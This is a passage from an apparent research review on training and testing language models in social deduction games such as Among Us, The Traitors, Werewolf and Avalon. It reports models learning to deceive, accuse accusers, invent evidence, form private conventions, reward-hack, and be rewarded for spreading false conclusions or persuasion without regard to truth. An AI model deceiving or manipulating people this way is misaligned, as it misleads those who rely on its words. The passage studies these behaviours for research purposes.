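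The speaking reward reinforces this silence. Suppose four players are left and a crewmate suspects the other three equally. When one of them stays silent, the crewmate follows the rule and clears that player, so the probability they assign to the real imposter rises from one third to one half. With two such crewmates listening, the silent player receives a reward of 0.33 for a blank message, even though the signal the crew has agreed on has nothing to do with who the imposter is.

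Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by freezing one crewmate, which kept a policy trained only to listen while the others continued to learn. The frozen crewmate keeps talking, so a crew that ejects whoever speaks will sometimes eject one of its own. It also can't learn a private code, so the others have to persuade it in language it already understands. A separate penalty for straying from the original model's language kept the messages in English. If this penalty was too weak, the models soon produced random tokens.

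Neither measure makes the messages more truthful. The frozen crewmate cannot check a sighting in another room, so invented evidence can persuade it just as real evidence can.

### The reward with its sign reversed

Sarkar and colleagues trained imposters with the same speaking reward multiplied by −1. If an imposter's message lowers the summed belief from 2.0 to 1.4, the imposter earns 0.6. It can do this by casting doubt on the evidence against it or directing suspicion at someone else. The reward is greatest when every crewmate becomes certain that the imposter is innocent.

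Crewmates and imposters then trained through self-play, repeatedly playing against earlier versions of each other. The imposters learned to imitate the way crewmates talked and to accuse their accusers. Crewmates that hadn't seen the murder tended to back up what others said, which sometimes helped the imposter. In one published game, the imposter, Pink, says that Orange is probably guilty, and the crew ejects Orange by two votes to one.

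The crew's win rate nevertheless settled between 0.51 and 0.56 after a few rounds of self-play, depending on the training run. Crewmates that had trained only against the original imposter were already fairly hard to beat.

### Untrained models in The Traitors

Larger language models can deceive in such games without being trained to. In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) had existing models play a game with three traitors and seven faithful players. The traitors know one another and secretly eliminate a faithful player each night. By day, everyone talks and votes to eject someone, and the game then reveals that player's role. The faithful win by ejecting all the traitors, and the traitors win once they equal or outnumber the faithful.

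Each model played ten games, in which it took every role.

| Model | Traitors that survived | Votes by faithful players that named a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |

GPT-4o's faithful players voted for traitors less often than they would have by chance. At the first vote, three of the eight players a faithful player can choose from are traitors, so random votes would be right 37.5% of the time. Something was therefore steering the faithful towards innocent players. In one game, the traitors privately agreed to kill an observant player and throw suspicion on another, and the faithful adopted that suspicion.

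Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. The games can't separate the two, because GPT-4o traitors played only against GPT-4o faithful players. The traitors' survival could reflect skilful lying, poor detection or both. Games that mix models would help, but Curvo leaves them to future work. Curvo also acknowledges that ten games per model is a small number.

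The traitors were instructed to blend in and cast suspicion on faithful players, so their deception was prompted. Curvo's measures all come from votes and eliminations, so they don't show whether faithful players also invented evidence. Invented evidence would also be harder to detect than in Among Us, because The Traitors has no rooms or sightings and players can make claims about little except one another's words and votes.

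### Later training on Werewolf and Avalon

Researchers have since trained larger models on similar games. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a model learns Werewolf by playing against itself. One team always wins, however badly both play, so a reward for winning also reinforces poor messages. Training easily failed through severe reward hacking, where a model gets reward without playing well. To prevent this, the model first had to imitate good games, and a filter had to remove low-quality turns. The speaking reward in Among Us avoids part of this problem by scoring each message separately.

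Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, also score each message, but their reward contains no reference to the truth. Before a player speaks, a language model writes three replies that the player would like to hear from the next speaker and three that it would not. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, rewrites the player's planned message. It earns

reward = summed log probability of the desired replies − summed log probability of the undesired ones

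A third model stands in for the next speaker and supplies the probabilities. Nobody measures what the next speaker believes, so an insincere reply would count as much as a sincere one.

The table shows win rates over 50 games per setting when a whole team used the rewritten messages. In Avalon, the good side has to pick trustworthy teams for missions, while the evil side tries to sabotage them.

| Team | Original messages | Rewritten messages |
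|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, villagers | 18% | 52% |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 80% | 88% |
| Avalon, good side | 72% | 72% |
| Avalon, evil side | 16% | 50% |

The reward helped both villagers, who need the group to find the truth, and Avalon's evil side, which needs to keep the group from finding it. Sarkar and colleagues had to reverse their reward's sign to train imposters, but this reward needs no change because the player's role determines which replies it tries to get. Zhang, Ye and colleagues warn that others could use such persuasive skills for manipulation.

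After their models had learned little from wins alone, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues rewarded one model directly for spreading a false conclusion. The model played One Night Werewolf as the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The Minion chose an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player. Votes for the chosen player rose by 28.7% for the most responsive of five models and by 2.1% for the least.

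Another experiment trained all the players on the good side together, rewarding them for identifying roles and moving the group's votes in a useful direction. Their win rate in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Against nine other models playing the wolves, the trained side won between 72% and 96% of its games.

An experiment that used only prompts suggests why the reward should cover both skills. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others, its win rate on the good side fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told it to estimate everyone's role, the rate rose to 34%. Persuasion can hurt a team that has the wrong suspect, which is consistent with the Among Us result, where listening contributed most of the gain.

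The near-perfect win rate in Werewolf needs a further test, because the silent crew also won almost every game. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues changed the wolves but not the teammates. Every good player was a copy of the same trained model, so the team could be relying partly on a private convention. The trained players still made repetitive accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly, which could be a sign of such a convention but could equally be clumsy play. Replacing one teammate with an untrained model, much as Sarkar and colleagues did with their frozen crewmate, would help to show which it is.

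Zhang, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding persuasion can increase a model's influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. They propose checking whether the model understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a worthwhile goal. A crewmate that invents a sighting to expose the real imposter could pass all three checks, but it would fail a separate constraint on truthfulness, which they suggest deployed systems may also need.
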